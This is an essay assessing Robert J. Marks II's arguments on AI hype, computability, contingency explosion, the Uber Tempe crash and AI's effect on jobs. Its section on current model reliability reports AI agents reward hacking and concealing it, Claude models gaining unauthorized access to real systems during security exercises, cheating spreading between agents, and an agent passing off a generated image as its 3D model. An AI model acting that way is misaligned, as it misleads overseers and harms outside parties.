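# Robert J. Marks II on AI hype and the limits of deep learning

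## Who Marks is and what he means by AI hype

Robert J. Marks II is an American electrical engineer, a Distinguished Professor at Baylor University in Texas, and a persistent critic of what he sees as the overselling of artificial intelligence. From 1992 to 1997 he edited *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks*, a journal of the largest professional society for electrical engineers, and with Russell Reed he wrote *Neural Smithing* (1999), a textbook on training neural networks. For general readers, he has written *Non-Computable You* (2022), about what he thinks computers will never do, and columns for Newsmax and Mind Matters News. Marks (2026) gave these details in a letter offering himself as a lecturer, in which he also called large language models "incredible" and predicted that they would change how people do everything. So he objects to the forecasts people make about AI but doesn't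 doubt that the technology matters.

He also directs the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence. Fox News' *Extra* (2025) introduced him as its director and placed the center at the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank known for promoting intelligent design, the view that living things show the work of a designing mind. Biologists overwhelmingly reject that view. The affiliation matters because the institute has a stake in human minds being special, much as AI companies have a stake in the opposite. It doesn't show whether Marks is right about any particular forecast.

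### What he thinks a computer is

The systems Marks writes about mostly use deep learning. A neural network is a set of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a new number to the next layer. To train the network, engineers feed it examples, measure how far its output is from the right one, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Backpropagation works out those shifts, from the last layer back to the first. "Deep" means that the network has many layers. A large language model is a deep network trained to predict the next piece of a text, across an enormous body of writing. The usual measure of a model's size is its number of weights, also called parameters.

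In *Why You Are Not — and Cannot Be — Computable*, Marks (2022) defines an algorithm as a step-by-step set of instructions for a task, like a cake recipe or directions to his house. He starts from the premise that computers run only algorithms, so no AI system can ever perform a task that no algorithm can perform.

Few computer scientists would dispute the premise that computers only run algorithms. Training and running a network are both arithmetic, and Marks allows that an algorithm may include random steps. But the premise alone rules out very little, because someone still has to show that a given task is non-algorithmic. His opening examples, the taste of a lemon and the pain of having a broken wrist set, are experiences rather than tasks. His case that creativity is non-computable needs further argument. He counts all mathematical proofs as algorithmic, along with an engineer's use of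 Newton's laws. His added claim that computers do only what humans program them to do is weaker, because engineers write the training procedure but not the billions of weights it produces.

The premise is therefore of little use in judging hype, because a limit in principle on what algorithms can achieve doesn't show how far or how fast they will progress within that limit. Marks relies on history for that.

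### The hype curve

In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, Marks told Fox News that all technology goes through what he calls a hype curve. That summer he described its stages to the *Fortune* reporter Will Daniel: a rise, a peak, a growing recognition of the technology's limits, a trough of cynicism, and finally an "asymptote of reality", where opinion settles close to the truth (Daniel, 2023, *A.I. hype could signal the start of the ‘fourth industrial revolution’*). The consultancy Gartner has published a "hype cycle" with much the same shape since 1995.

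In an interview transcribed in Mind Matters' *Robert J. Marks* (2022), Marks blamed AI hype on websites that earn money by the click, journalists who don't understand AI, companies with a brand to build, and fellow professors who need grants. Two techniques help them. In what he calls "seductive semantics", a headline describes an AI as "self-aware" without defining the term. By a loose enough definition, his car is self-aware too, since it beeps when he backs towards a wall. In "seductive optics", a humanlike package makes software look cleverer than it is. His example is Sophia, a robot that has a moving face and received Saudi citizenship.

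This is good advice for reading the news. The curve is less useful for prediction, because it describes what people expect of a technology and has no dates. While expectations are rising, an observer can't tell whether the peak is a month or ten years away. Marks told Daniel in July 2023 that AI was in "a bubble". Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, had just reached a market value of $1 trillion, and in October 2025 it passed $5 trillion. That doesn't refute him, since bubbles can grow for years before they burst, but it does show that his diagnosis was little help in predicting the next two years.

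### The article of May 2023

Marks made his fullest case in a short Mind Matters article, *Another AI Hype Bubble Pops* (2023). A reprint dated 6 May (Marks, 2023) used the article's subtitle, *The Age of Improving Giant AI Models Like ChatGPT is Over*, as its title.

The article begins with a remark by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that the era of giant models was ending. Marks contrasts this with the philosopher David Chalmers's forecast of machine sentience, then cites earlier forecasts. In July 1958 the *New York Times* ran a wire report on the perceptron, an early neural network by the Cornell researcher Frank Rosenblatt. According to the report, the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. Decades later Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, forecast that AI would outdo radiologists within five years. Marks counts this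 as another failed forecast.

He argues that these all have "delayed scrutiny" in common. The promised advance is always due in five years, ten years, or someday, and by then the audience has moved on.

Marks also holds that AI advances through rare "flashes of genius", each a single leap nearly to the top of a mountain, after which other researchers add small steps and discover the limits. The perceptron was one such leap. With only one layer of adjustable weights, it could separate two classes only if a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, could divide them. Backpropagation, which Marks credits to Paul Werbos's Harvard dissertation, removed that limit by making networks of several layers trainable. These networks then ran into the "curse of dimensionality", in which the number of examples a network needs can grow enormously as its inputs multiply. Deep convolutional networks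 overcame this problem by applying the same small filter all over an image, which leaves far fewer weights to learn. Marks also lists generative adversarial networks, the 2014 invention behind many deepfakes. Oddly for an article about ChatGPT, he leaves out the transformer, the 2017 design on which ChatGPT runs.

The charge of delayed scrutiny is only partly fair. Any forecast has to wait to be checked, and a date lets others check it. Marks can say Hinton was wrong because Hinton named a period that has now passed. The charge fits the undated 1958 report better, but even there the record is mixed. Rosenblatt's machine did none of what the Navy promised, though other neural networks can now talk, see and write.

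Marks's examples are also selective. He picked forecasts that were too bold, but other forecasts about AI have been too cautious. Donald Wunsch, a neural network researcher at Missouri University of Science and Technology and a guest on Marks's podcast, recalled in Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that he had once expected it to take a century for a computer to beat a human champion at Go, which happened about a decade ago.

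In the 2022 interview, Marks wrongly offered Winograd schemas as a test that AI had failed to conquer. These are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. For example, if I can't cut down a tree with an axe because "it's too small", is the tree or the axe too small? By 2019, language models had passed 90% accuracy on the standard set of schemas, and a review by Vid Kocijan and colleagues, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, had appeared in January 2022.

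### What Altman and Chalmers said

Altman spoke at an MIT event in April 2023. Marks's quotation omits some words and adds others in brackets, but it matches the sentence other outlets printed, which said that the era of giant models was ending and "we'll make them better in other ways". The problem is the conclusion Marks draws from it. According to Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, Altman's stated reason was that developers should focus on "rapidly increasing capability" rather than parameter count. He would welcome using several smaller models together if that worked. He compared the competition over parameters to chipmakers' race in the 1990s to advertise the highest clock speed, and VentureBeat quotes him as adding that "maybe parameter count will trend up for sure".

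So Altman expected models to keep improving, perhaps quickly, and thought size was a poor measure of that improvement. Marks's title is nearly the opposite. Marks also writes that by "other ways" Altman "means another flash of genius is needed", but Altman doesn't say this in any of these reports. The closest match is WIRED's own paraphrase, in the blurb to *OpenAI’s CEO Says the Age of Giant AI Models Is Already Over*, that future strides "will require new ideas".

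Marks makes a larger error with Chalmers, whom he reports as saying that "today's large language AI has a 20% chance of sentience in 10 years". The figure seems to come from a November 2022 lecture. In its slides, *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?*, Chalmers (2022) gave two separate estimates, both with question marks. He put the chance of consciousness below 10% for the language models of the day and above 20% for AI in 2032. The second estimate was for what he calls LLM+ systems, which are language models extended with senses, a body (possibly a virtual one), memory and unified goals. Marks merged the two estimates. A headline reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, *AI could have 20% chance of sentience in 10 years* (2022), had already dropped the distinction. Marks's wording is close to the headline's, but it is unclear whether he took it from there.

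Chalmers explains his numbers in the written version, *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023). He considers six things that consciousness might require and that current models arguably lack, such as biology, senses and a lasting model of oneself. If each has at least a one-in-three chance of being necessary, and the six are independent, a system lacking all of them has at most a (2/3)⁶ chance of being conscious, or about 9%. For the extended systems, he multiplies at least a 50% chance that someone builds them within a decade by at least a 50% chance that they would then be conscious, and gets at least 25%. He warns readers not to take the exact figures too seriously.

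These inputs may be far too generous, but Chalmers shows his arithmetic and plays down the result, which makes him a poor fit for the "snake oil salesmen" of Marks's closing paragraph. Marks is also wrong that Altman's remark counts against Chalmers. Altman said nothing about sentience, and Chalmers's forecast depended on improving language models in ways beyond making them bigger. The forecast runs to 2032, so it is too early to call it a failure.

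### Did the age of improvement end?

Models kept growing, contrary to one possible reading of the title. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI never disclosed the figure for GPT-4, the newest model when Marks wrote, but The Decoder's *Large language models* relays an unconfirmed report of one trillion, about six times as many as GPT-3. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and called it its largest model yet, and that July the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters. Altman's version of the point still has some merit, since OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers within five months, saying that the much cheaper GPT-4.1 did about as well on many tasks.

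If the title means that models would stop improving, as most readers would take it, it was wrong. The clearest evidence is the arrival of reasoning models. To build one, developers give a language model problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding, and let it write out long attempts. They then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to make the kinds of attempt that ended in a right answer more likely. OpenAI announced the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a cleaner test, in which it trained an existing model by reinforcement learning only, without changing the model's size. The score on the same exam rose from about 16% to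 71%.

The view that progress was running out kept coming back, and it wasn't foolish. In January 2025 the economist Gary Smith argued on Marks's podcast (transcribed in Mind Matters, 2025) that adding more text brings diminishing returns, just as a tenth physics textbook teaches little after the first nine. When GPT-5 came out that August, Newport, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, judged it only marginally better than its predecessors at some things and worse at others. Later results made that judgment out of date. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* reports that Altman told a Stanford audience that an OpenAI model had disproved a long-standing mathematical conjecture and that mathematicians were now asking what this meant for their field. He also conceded that on very long tasks that call for judgment, models still "seem much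 worse than people".

The remaining reading, that further improvement needs new ideas, holds up in a modest form. Smith may well be right about text. Much of the gain after 2023 came from a different kind of training, as one would expect if adding more text and parameters was no longer enough. But scale still mattered. OpenAI reported that o1 improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to work on each problem, so the new method gave developers new things to scale up. Altman, who has a company to finance, told the Stanford audience that betting against scaling now looked "quite misguided", and the results support him on this.

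Judging by its origins, the reasoning model was hardly a flash of genius in Marks's sense. Reinforcement learning is decades old, and Marks himself mentions its use in chess and Go. OpenAI had already used a form of it to make ChatGPT helpful, and researchers had known since 2022 that language models do better when they write out their working. Combining these at scale looks like the patient refinement that Marks says yields only "baby steps", yet it produced a huge advance, which his theory doesn't allow for. He could reply that the combination was itself a flash of genius, but it came sixteen months after his article. If such flashes come that soon, there is little reason to announce the end of an age.

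Marks has since retreated to a safer claim. He told Wunsch in January 2026 that exponential growth is never sustainable and that the curve must eventually level out, though he did not know when or how. That is very probably true, but it gives no date, which is what he objected to in the Navy's 1958 forecast.

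## Why complex AI systems fail in unforeseen ways

Marks also has a mathematical reason for doubting bold forecasts. In an episode of his podcast that Mind Matters News (2021) transcribed, he said he had vetoed a front-door lock that opens with a phone app because too much could go wrong with an app, while a key lock is simple and reliable. He applied the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. AGI would have to be very complex, and in his view the ways for things to go wrong grow exponentially as complexity grows linearly.

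Marks gives the technical version of this argument in a paper with Samuel Haug, then a recent Baylor graduate, and William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher best known for defending intelligent design. In *Exponential Contingency Explosion*, Haug, Marks and Dembski (2022) claim a little less than Marks did on the podcast. They show that the number of situations a system may meet can grow exponentially. They say we should expect the number of nasty surprises to grow too, but they don't calculate how fast.

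### Counting the situations

Haug and colleagues use a washing machine with two sensors as their teaching example. One sensor weighs the load and reports "light" or "heavy". The other measures how cloudy the water is and reports "mild" or "dirty". They call each of the four possible combinations of readings a contingency.

Suppose an engineer tries the machine in all four contingencies and marks each one a success or a failure. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to fill in that test sheet, and only one of them has a success in every row. For larger systems, two formulas give the numbers:

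|X| = t^|E| · s^|A|

|Y| = |C|^|X|

Here |A| is the number of sensors, and s is the number of readings each sensor can give. |E| is the number of outside conditions that affect performance, such as room temperature, and t is the number of values each condition can take. Multiplying the number of combinations of readings by the number of combinations of conditions gives |X|, the number of contingencies. |C| is the number of grades a tester can award, two if the only grades are success and failure, and |Y| is the number of possible test sheets. For the washing machine, |X| = 2² = 4 and |Y| = 2⁴ = 16. If the room can also be cold, medium or hot, |X| rises to 3 × 4 = 12 and |Y| to 2¹² = 4,096.

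Full testing is impractical because of |X|, the number of contingencies, which doubles with each extra yes/no sensor. With 20 sensors, |X| is over a million, and |Y|, the number of possible test sheets, has more than 315,000 digits. The size of |Y| matters little, because any actual machine has only one test sheet, and Haug and colleagues themselves say that the possible sheets aren't equally likely.

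The doubling applies to what they call a conjunctive system, in which a tester has to judge the sensor readings together. In a disjunctive system, the response to each sensor doesn't depend on the others, so the tester can check the sensors one at a time, and the count is only s × |A|.

| Yes/no sensors | Contingencies if conjunctive | Contingencies if disjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 |
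| 10 | 1,024 | 20 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 |

Most real systems lie somewhere between these extremes. Haug and colleagues concede that outside conditions still combine even when the sensors are separate, so the full disjunctive count is s|A| · t^|E|. With 20 yes/no sensors and 10 yes/no outside conditions, that is 40,960, compared with about a billion for a conjunctive system.

Their most extreme example is a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels, with each pixel treated as a sensor. They multiply 256 brightness levels by three colours to get 768 values per pixel, and therefore 768^10,000, or about 10^28,854, possible images. But each pixel has a red, a green and a blue level at once, so it can take 256³ values, or about 16.8 million, and the correct total is about 10^72,247. In their terms, they used the disjunctive count for a conjunctive case. Their argument still holds because both totals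 are far too large to test. They also concede that their figure is "overstated", because it includes a vast number of images of random noise that a camera is unlikely to record.

### What designers miss and what helps

Haug and colleagues classify failures using a scheme borrowed from Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defense secretary. A known known is a contingency whose result the designers have already seen. A known unknown is one they have listed but not tested. An unknown unknown is missing from the list because even well-informed designers did not expect it. They add the "unknown known", or overlooked known, which is also missing from the list but is so obvious afterwards that the designer might "facepalm". Adding a missing condition multiplies the number of contingencies by the number of values that condition can take. If an engineer learns that room temperature matters and it has three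 possible values, there are three times as many contingencies to consider.

They apply the scheme to six failures. Three are overlooked knowns: IBM's Watson repeated an answer on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that the host had just ruled wrong, self-driving software mistook plastic bags for rocks or deer, and an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Two are known unknowns: a random move by the chess computer Deep Blue, and a wolf detector that had learned to look for snow. Only the sixth, a Soviet warning system that mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles in 1983, comes close to an unknown unknown. So by their own count, competent designers should have thought of half of these failures. That is a fair complaint about engineering practice but weak evidence that complexity makes failures impossible to foresee.

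They suggest sensible remedies. Expertise reduces the number of cases to test, since an engineer who knows which detergent is hardest on the machine can skip the others. Repeated testing and redesign also help, and they cite the lubricant WD-40, named for its inventor's fortieth attempt at a formula. Loose coupling, meaning fewer connections between parts, limits the number of cases because some of the counts are added instead of multiplied. Their example is Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system, which combines separate radar, missile and other subsystems. They quote a description of its "staggering complexity" and say it has a history of reliable performance. When an Aegis ship reaches a new area, the crew first runs the system with a hardware block on firing, to see whether anything there would make it fire.

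Aegis is Marks and Diaz's own example of a very complex system that works. Marks does take the remedies seriously. He and Diaz describe a research project to develop guidelines for limiting undesirable contingencies, and they call reliable performance the end goal of AI design ethics.

### The wolf detector

Haug and colleagues took the wolf case from a 2017 TEDx talk. In their version, a deep network mistook a husky for a wolf, and its programmers then found that all the wolves in the training pictures had snow around them.

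The original experiment, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), was quite different because Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin made the detector bad on purpose. They chose 20 training pictures by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then trained a simple classifier on features that an existing deep network had extracted from the pictures. The classifier predicted "wolf" for new pictures with snow or a light background and "husky" for the rest.

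The researchers wanted to know whether people would notice. They showed ten of the detector's predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the detector, and 12 suggested that it might be using snow as a clue. The researchers then showed them which parts of each image had most influenced the detector's answer. After that, only three students trusted it, and 25 mentioned snow.

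The designers of this system therefore foresaw its failure. The case does illustrate a weakness of deep learning often called brittleness. A trained system may rely on a clue that works in familiar conditions and fails elsewhere. But 20 badly chosen pictures caused this failure, and better ones would have helped without changing the number of possible images. The experiment also points to a remedy that Haug and colleagues don't discuss, which is to examine what a system relies on instead of only testing it in more situations.

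### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Haug and colleagues blame the crash on "a clash between three sensors": radar, a camera and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Their source is an NPR story, which also ran as KPBS's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019). In that story, "a fusion" of three sensor systems is how the car was meant to detect objects, but Haug and colleagues misread it as the cause of the crash.

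The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the collision. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Using lidar data alone, the software then changed her label repeatedly, with labels including "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time the label changed, it stopped using its record of where she had been. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay put or move along the next lane, although she was walking steadily across the road.

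The software recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It then withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it worried about false alarms. By then the car could not stop in time within the braking limits Uber had set, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

Haug and colleagues are right that the designers overlooked something obvious, since the system made no allowance for jaywalkers. But the NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's poor safety practices among the contributing factors. It also found that Uber had not adequately managed the "anticipated" risk from the system's limitations. Uber had put an operator in the car because it expected its software to make mistakes.

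The crash is also a poor example of a contingency explosion. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and someone crossing a road away from a crosswalk is hardly a rare combination of events. A single rule that discards an object's history can cause trouble in a vast number of contingencies, and changing that rule can fix many of them. Uber changed the rule and, according to Fortune (2019), told investigators that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

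Haug and colleagues could have used this crash to make a stronger case for loose coupling. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies feared that the two radars would interfere with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for resolving conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path, assuming ideal sensors. Its own system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, so a simpler, independent system might well have saved her life.

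### From counting to AGI

Haug and colleagues end by warning that general AI needs a complexity "which will eventually birth contingency counts difficult to address". This is true if addressing the contingencies means testing every one, but it doesn't follow that such a system would often fail.

A system's failure rate depends on how often each situation arises and whether the system handles it. Adding a third sensor to the washing machine raises the number of contingencies from four to eight, but if the machine works in all eight, its failure rate is still zero. Extra sensors can even make a system safer. By this measure, a car with lidar and a camera faces more contingencies than one with only a camera, but both cars meet the same pedestrians, and the lidar helps detect them in the dark. Haug and colleagues concede that exponential growth is the worst case and that some contingencies are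 too improbable to consider. Marks left out these qualifications when he said on the podcast that the ways for things to go wrong grow exponentially.

The count also treats each contingency as a separate problem, as it would be for a machine that had to store a separate response to every combination of readings. Trained networks instead generalise, responding similarly to similar inputs. The image classifiers that made deep learning famous in the 2010s learned from a little over a million photographs, a tiny fraction of the possible images, and could then label most new photographs correctly.

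Haug and colleagues build on the "no free lunch" theorems, which give them a partial answer. The theorems show that if you make no assumptions about which problems you will face, no search method does better on average than any other. But Haug and colleagues accept that a designer's knowledge can make one method better than another, and the real world is regular enough for some assumptions to work very well. They concede much the same in their remark about random noise, which implies that the images a system will actually meet are a tiny, orderly subset of those they counted. The wolf detector shows that relying on generalisation is risky, because a system can generalise from the wrong feature.

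The number of contingencies grows just as explosively for people. A human eye has more than 100 million light-sensitive cells, so by this formula a human driver meets far more contingencies than a car with 20 yes/no sensors. No examiner has ever tested a driver on all of them. Haug and colleagues say their analysis applies to all complex systems, and they offer no reason to exempt people. Marks could reply that people understand what they see and computers don't, but then his argument would depend on that claim about understanding, and counting contingencies would add nothing to it.

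The argument still supports a more modest conclusion, close to the paper's, which presents AGI as difficult but not impossible. Nobody can ensure that a general system is safe by testing it in every situation. Developers have to test a sample and hope it is representative, and sometimes it won't be.

### How reliable current models are

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published test results on "reward hacking", in which an AI agent cheats at a task instead of doing it properly. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running commands on a computer. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the scenarios,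 in which an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

The models faced the same scenarios, so the number of situations can't explain a nearly eightyfold difference between them. The most capable models didn't do worst either, though one might expect them to if greater complexity brought more failures. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the strongest models available, and Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs.

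These results don't show that the best models are reliable in general. The margins of error are wide, and Faisal notes that the ranking changes when the test is whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in material it reads. Google's newest models were among the best on that test. Cheating is also widespread. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all five cheating, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

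Tests like these cover only situations that someone thought to include. A case from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supports Marks's worry better. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which the company published in September 2026, describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their task recklessly. It had never tested an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its intended limits. It admits that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents and that other gaps probably remain.

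This is close to an unknown unknown, and it happened to a company with plenty of expertise and a strong interest in preventing it. Still, the failures came from two general tendencies that Anthropic had already seen in milder forms, so better training could reduce them in many situations at once. There is some sign that it has. When Anthropic simulated one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time, which is a large improvement but still far too high.

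Such incidents also seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, looked more closely at 9.2 million with signs of possible internet access, and found no other cases as severe. But a low failure rate is only partly reassuring when a single failure can harm outsiders.

Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, which fits the advice about loose coupling. That advice is harder to follow when AI agents work together. Haug and colleagues recommend swarms of simple units because a swarm can lose many members and still do its job. This assumes that the units don't pick up one another's faults, but AI agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour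 cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

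## Jobs, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons

Marks has been telling audiences since at least 2019 that machines won't replace them. That year he joined a panel called "Will 'Smart' Machines Take Over Our Jobs?" at the launch of the Bradley Center in Dallas, and Mind Matters published his remarks as *There's One Thing Only Humans Can Do*. In January 2022 he gave a talk in Dallas on whether thinking machines will replace humans. The full headline of *Marks*, a short Mind Matters notice of the talk, says they can't.

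He explained his reasoning in a radio interview that September, two months before the release of ChatGPT. According to the partial transcript in Mind Matters' *AI Is Not Taking Away Our Jobs*, he said that a job is in danger if an algorithm can describe it, and gave travel agents and toll collectors as examples. He thought jobs that require creativity, understanding or sentience were "probably in less danger", and that AI would serve as a tool in them. He also expected AI to create jobs, and thought people would adapt even if the change "might be painful". He expected chief executives and military commanders to keep the final decision, because they face situations unlike anything in an AI's training.

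By January 2026, Marks no longer qualified his answer with "probably". In his lecture summary, he asks whether machines will eventually replace attorneys, physicians, computer programmers and world leaders, and answers "no", arguing that AI will never have emotions, creativity or understanding. He calls the technology "disruptive" in the same letter.

This could mean that AI can't do a whole job, that it won't shrink an occupation, or that it won't reduce employment overall. The first claim doesn't imply the other two. Toll collectors lost their jobs because electronic tags and cameras made the booths unnecessary, even though no machine did everything an attendant did. If software lets three lawyers do the work of four, a firm may employ fewer lawyers even though no lawyer's whole job is automated. But cheaper legal work might attract enough new clients to keep all four busy.

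Marks's test for which jobs are in danger is also hard to apply. If "an algorithm can describe it" means that a person can write down the steps, the test misses many tasks that computers can do. Nobody can write down the steps for recognizing a face, for example, but trained networks do it well. If it means that some algorithm, including one found by training, can produce acceptable work, the test is true by definition but identifies vulnerable jobs only after a computer has done them. Asking whether a job requires understanding doesn't help either. Customers who order a logo are paying for the finished design, so software that draws a good one competes with the designer whether or not it understands anything.

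### Can AI do a whole job?

The Remote Labor Index is the most direct test so far of whether AI can do complete pieces of paid work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected past work, mainly from experienced freelancers on Upwork, and kept 240 projects, such as animations, floor plans and data analyses. Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed and the professional's finished version. Half of the projects took a person more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633.

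An AI agent gets the brief and the files and has to deliver the finished product. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's. The project counts as automated if a majority think the AI's version is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it.

At first, the best agent, Manus, succeeded in only 2.5% of projects, or six out of 240, and would have earned $1,720 of the $143,991 that clients had paid for the full set. Some agents delivered files that wouldn't open, or eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes.

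Scores then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the jump in mid-2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports the November result.

| Date | Best agent | Projects automated |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

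Part of this rise came from better working conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that the first agents had only an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. By mid-2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized their drafts. But better conditions can't explain most of the rise. Claude Opus 4.5 already had a much longer time limit and more software, yet it scored only about 4%. In Anthropic's November table, Fable 5.1 scored 17.9% and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored more than twice that.

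The evaluators have to be human for now. The Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom and submitted it. The picture was supposed to show GPT-5.5's 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the model to notice the mismatch, and AI judges are often bad at operating the software.

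The pattern of successes fits Marks's test poorly. If jobs that follow rules were the first to go, one would expect AI to succeed at them before creative work. But the few successful projects in 2025 were mostly ones that Mazeika and colleagues call creative, such as sound effects, logos and advertisements. In mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety listed digital art among the things that models could finish in minutes, while they still could not transcribe music. The centre also found that agents did no worse on projects that took people longer.

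Still, the index measures projects rather than jobs. It leaves out work that involves talking to clients or belonging to a team, and most of the work it covers is multimedia, so it provides little evidence about attorneys or physicians. Brand and Burnham argue that even very high scores wouldn't show that AI could take over whole professions, because the projects come with clear instructions and all the necessary files. They expect people to spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it, as programmers who use coding agents already do.

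So I think Marks is right about most whole jobs today, but his "never" looks much weaker than it did in 2025. An agent that fails 59% of the time can be more useful than it sounds if a client can recognize failures quickly. Evaluators in the original study took an average of 11 minutes to judge a piece of work, though they had the professional's version to compare it with.

### What happened to radiologists

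Hinton's forecast about radiologists is the best-known prediction that AI would eliminate an occupation. In *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts that Hinton told a Toronto conference in 2016 that people should stop training as radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most.

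Ten years after Hinton's advice, the United States has about 10% more active radiologists, according to Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026, employers were advertising 7,469 positions, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days.

Hinton has since said that he was talking only about analyzing images. That fairly describes his technical forecast but doesn't justify his advice, which assumed that a radiologist's job consists of reading scans. Radiologists also consult other doctors and monitor patients, and some perform procedures. Herpfer points out that if AI speeds up the reading, they can spend more time on their other work.

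So Marks was right to count this forecast as a failure, but it's less clear that it failed for his reasons. Radiologists could still be needed for reasons that don't depend on whether a computer can understand an X-ray. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, so a hospital would need radiologists even if software read every image perfectly. Nobody knows who would be liable for a diagnosis that an AI missed. Demand has also grown as the population ages and AI tools make scans cheaper and faster. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that case loads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

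Not every occupation has these protections. Insurers don't require a licensed illustrator to approve a logo, for example. Radiology shows that an occupation can grow while AI takes over some of its central tasks, but that doesn't mean illustrators or programmers will do as well.

### Employment as a whole

Mind Matters added a note to the September 2022 interview pointing out that US unemployment was only 3.7%, suggesting that if AI was taking all the jobs, it was doing so slowly. That was before ChatGPT, but the rate has barely changed since. HRD America's report on the November 2026 figures put it at 4.0%. Employment has clearly not collapsed overall, though unemployment can stay low while particular kinds of work disappear.

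According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers typically lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people a month in total.

The count relies on what companies say, so it is a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, since that sounds better to investors than weak sales. Another may stop hiring because of AI and never appear in the count. Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend, which supports Marks's prediction that AI would create jobs. But subtracting the layoffs from that estimate wouldn't give AI's net effect, because the layoff count is a total over three and a half years, while Goldman's estimate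 compares current employment with a trend.

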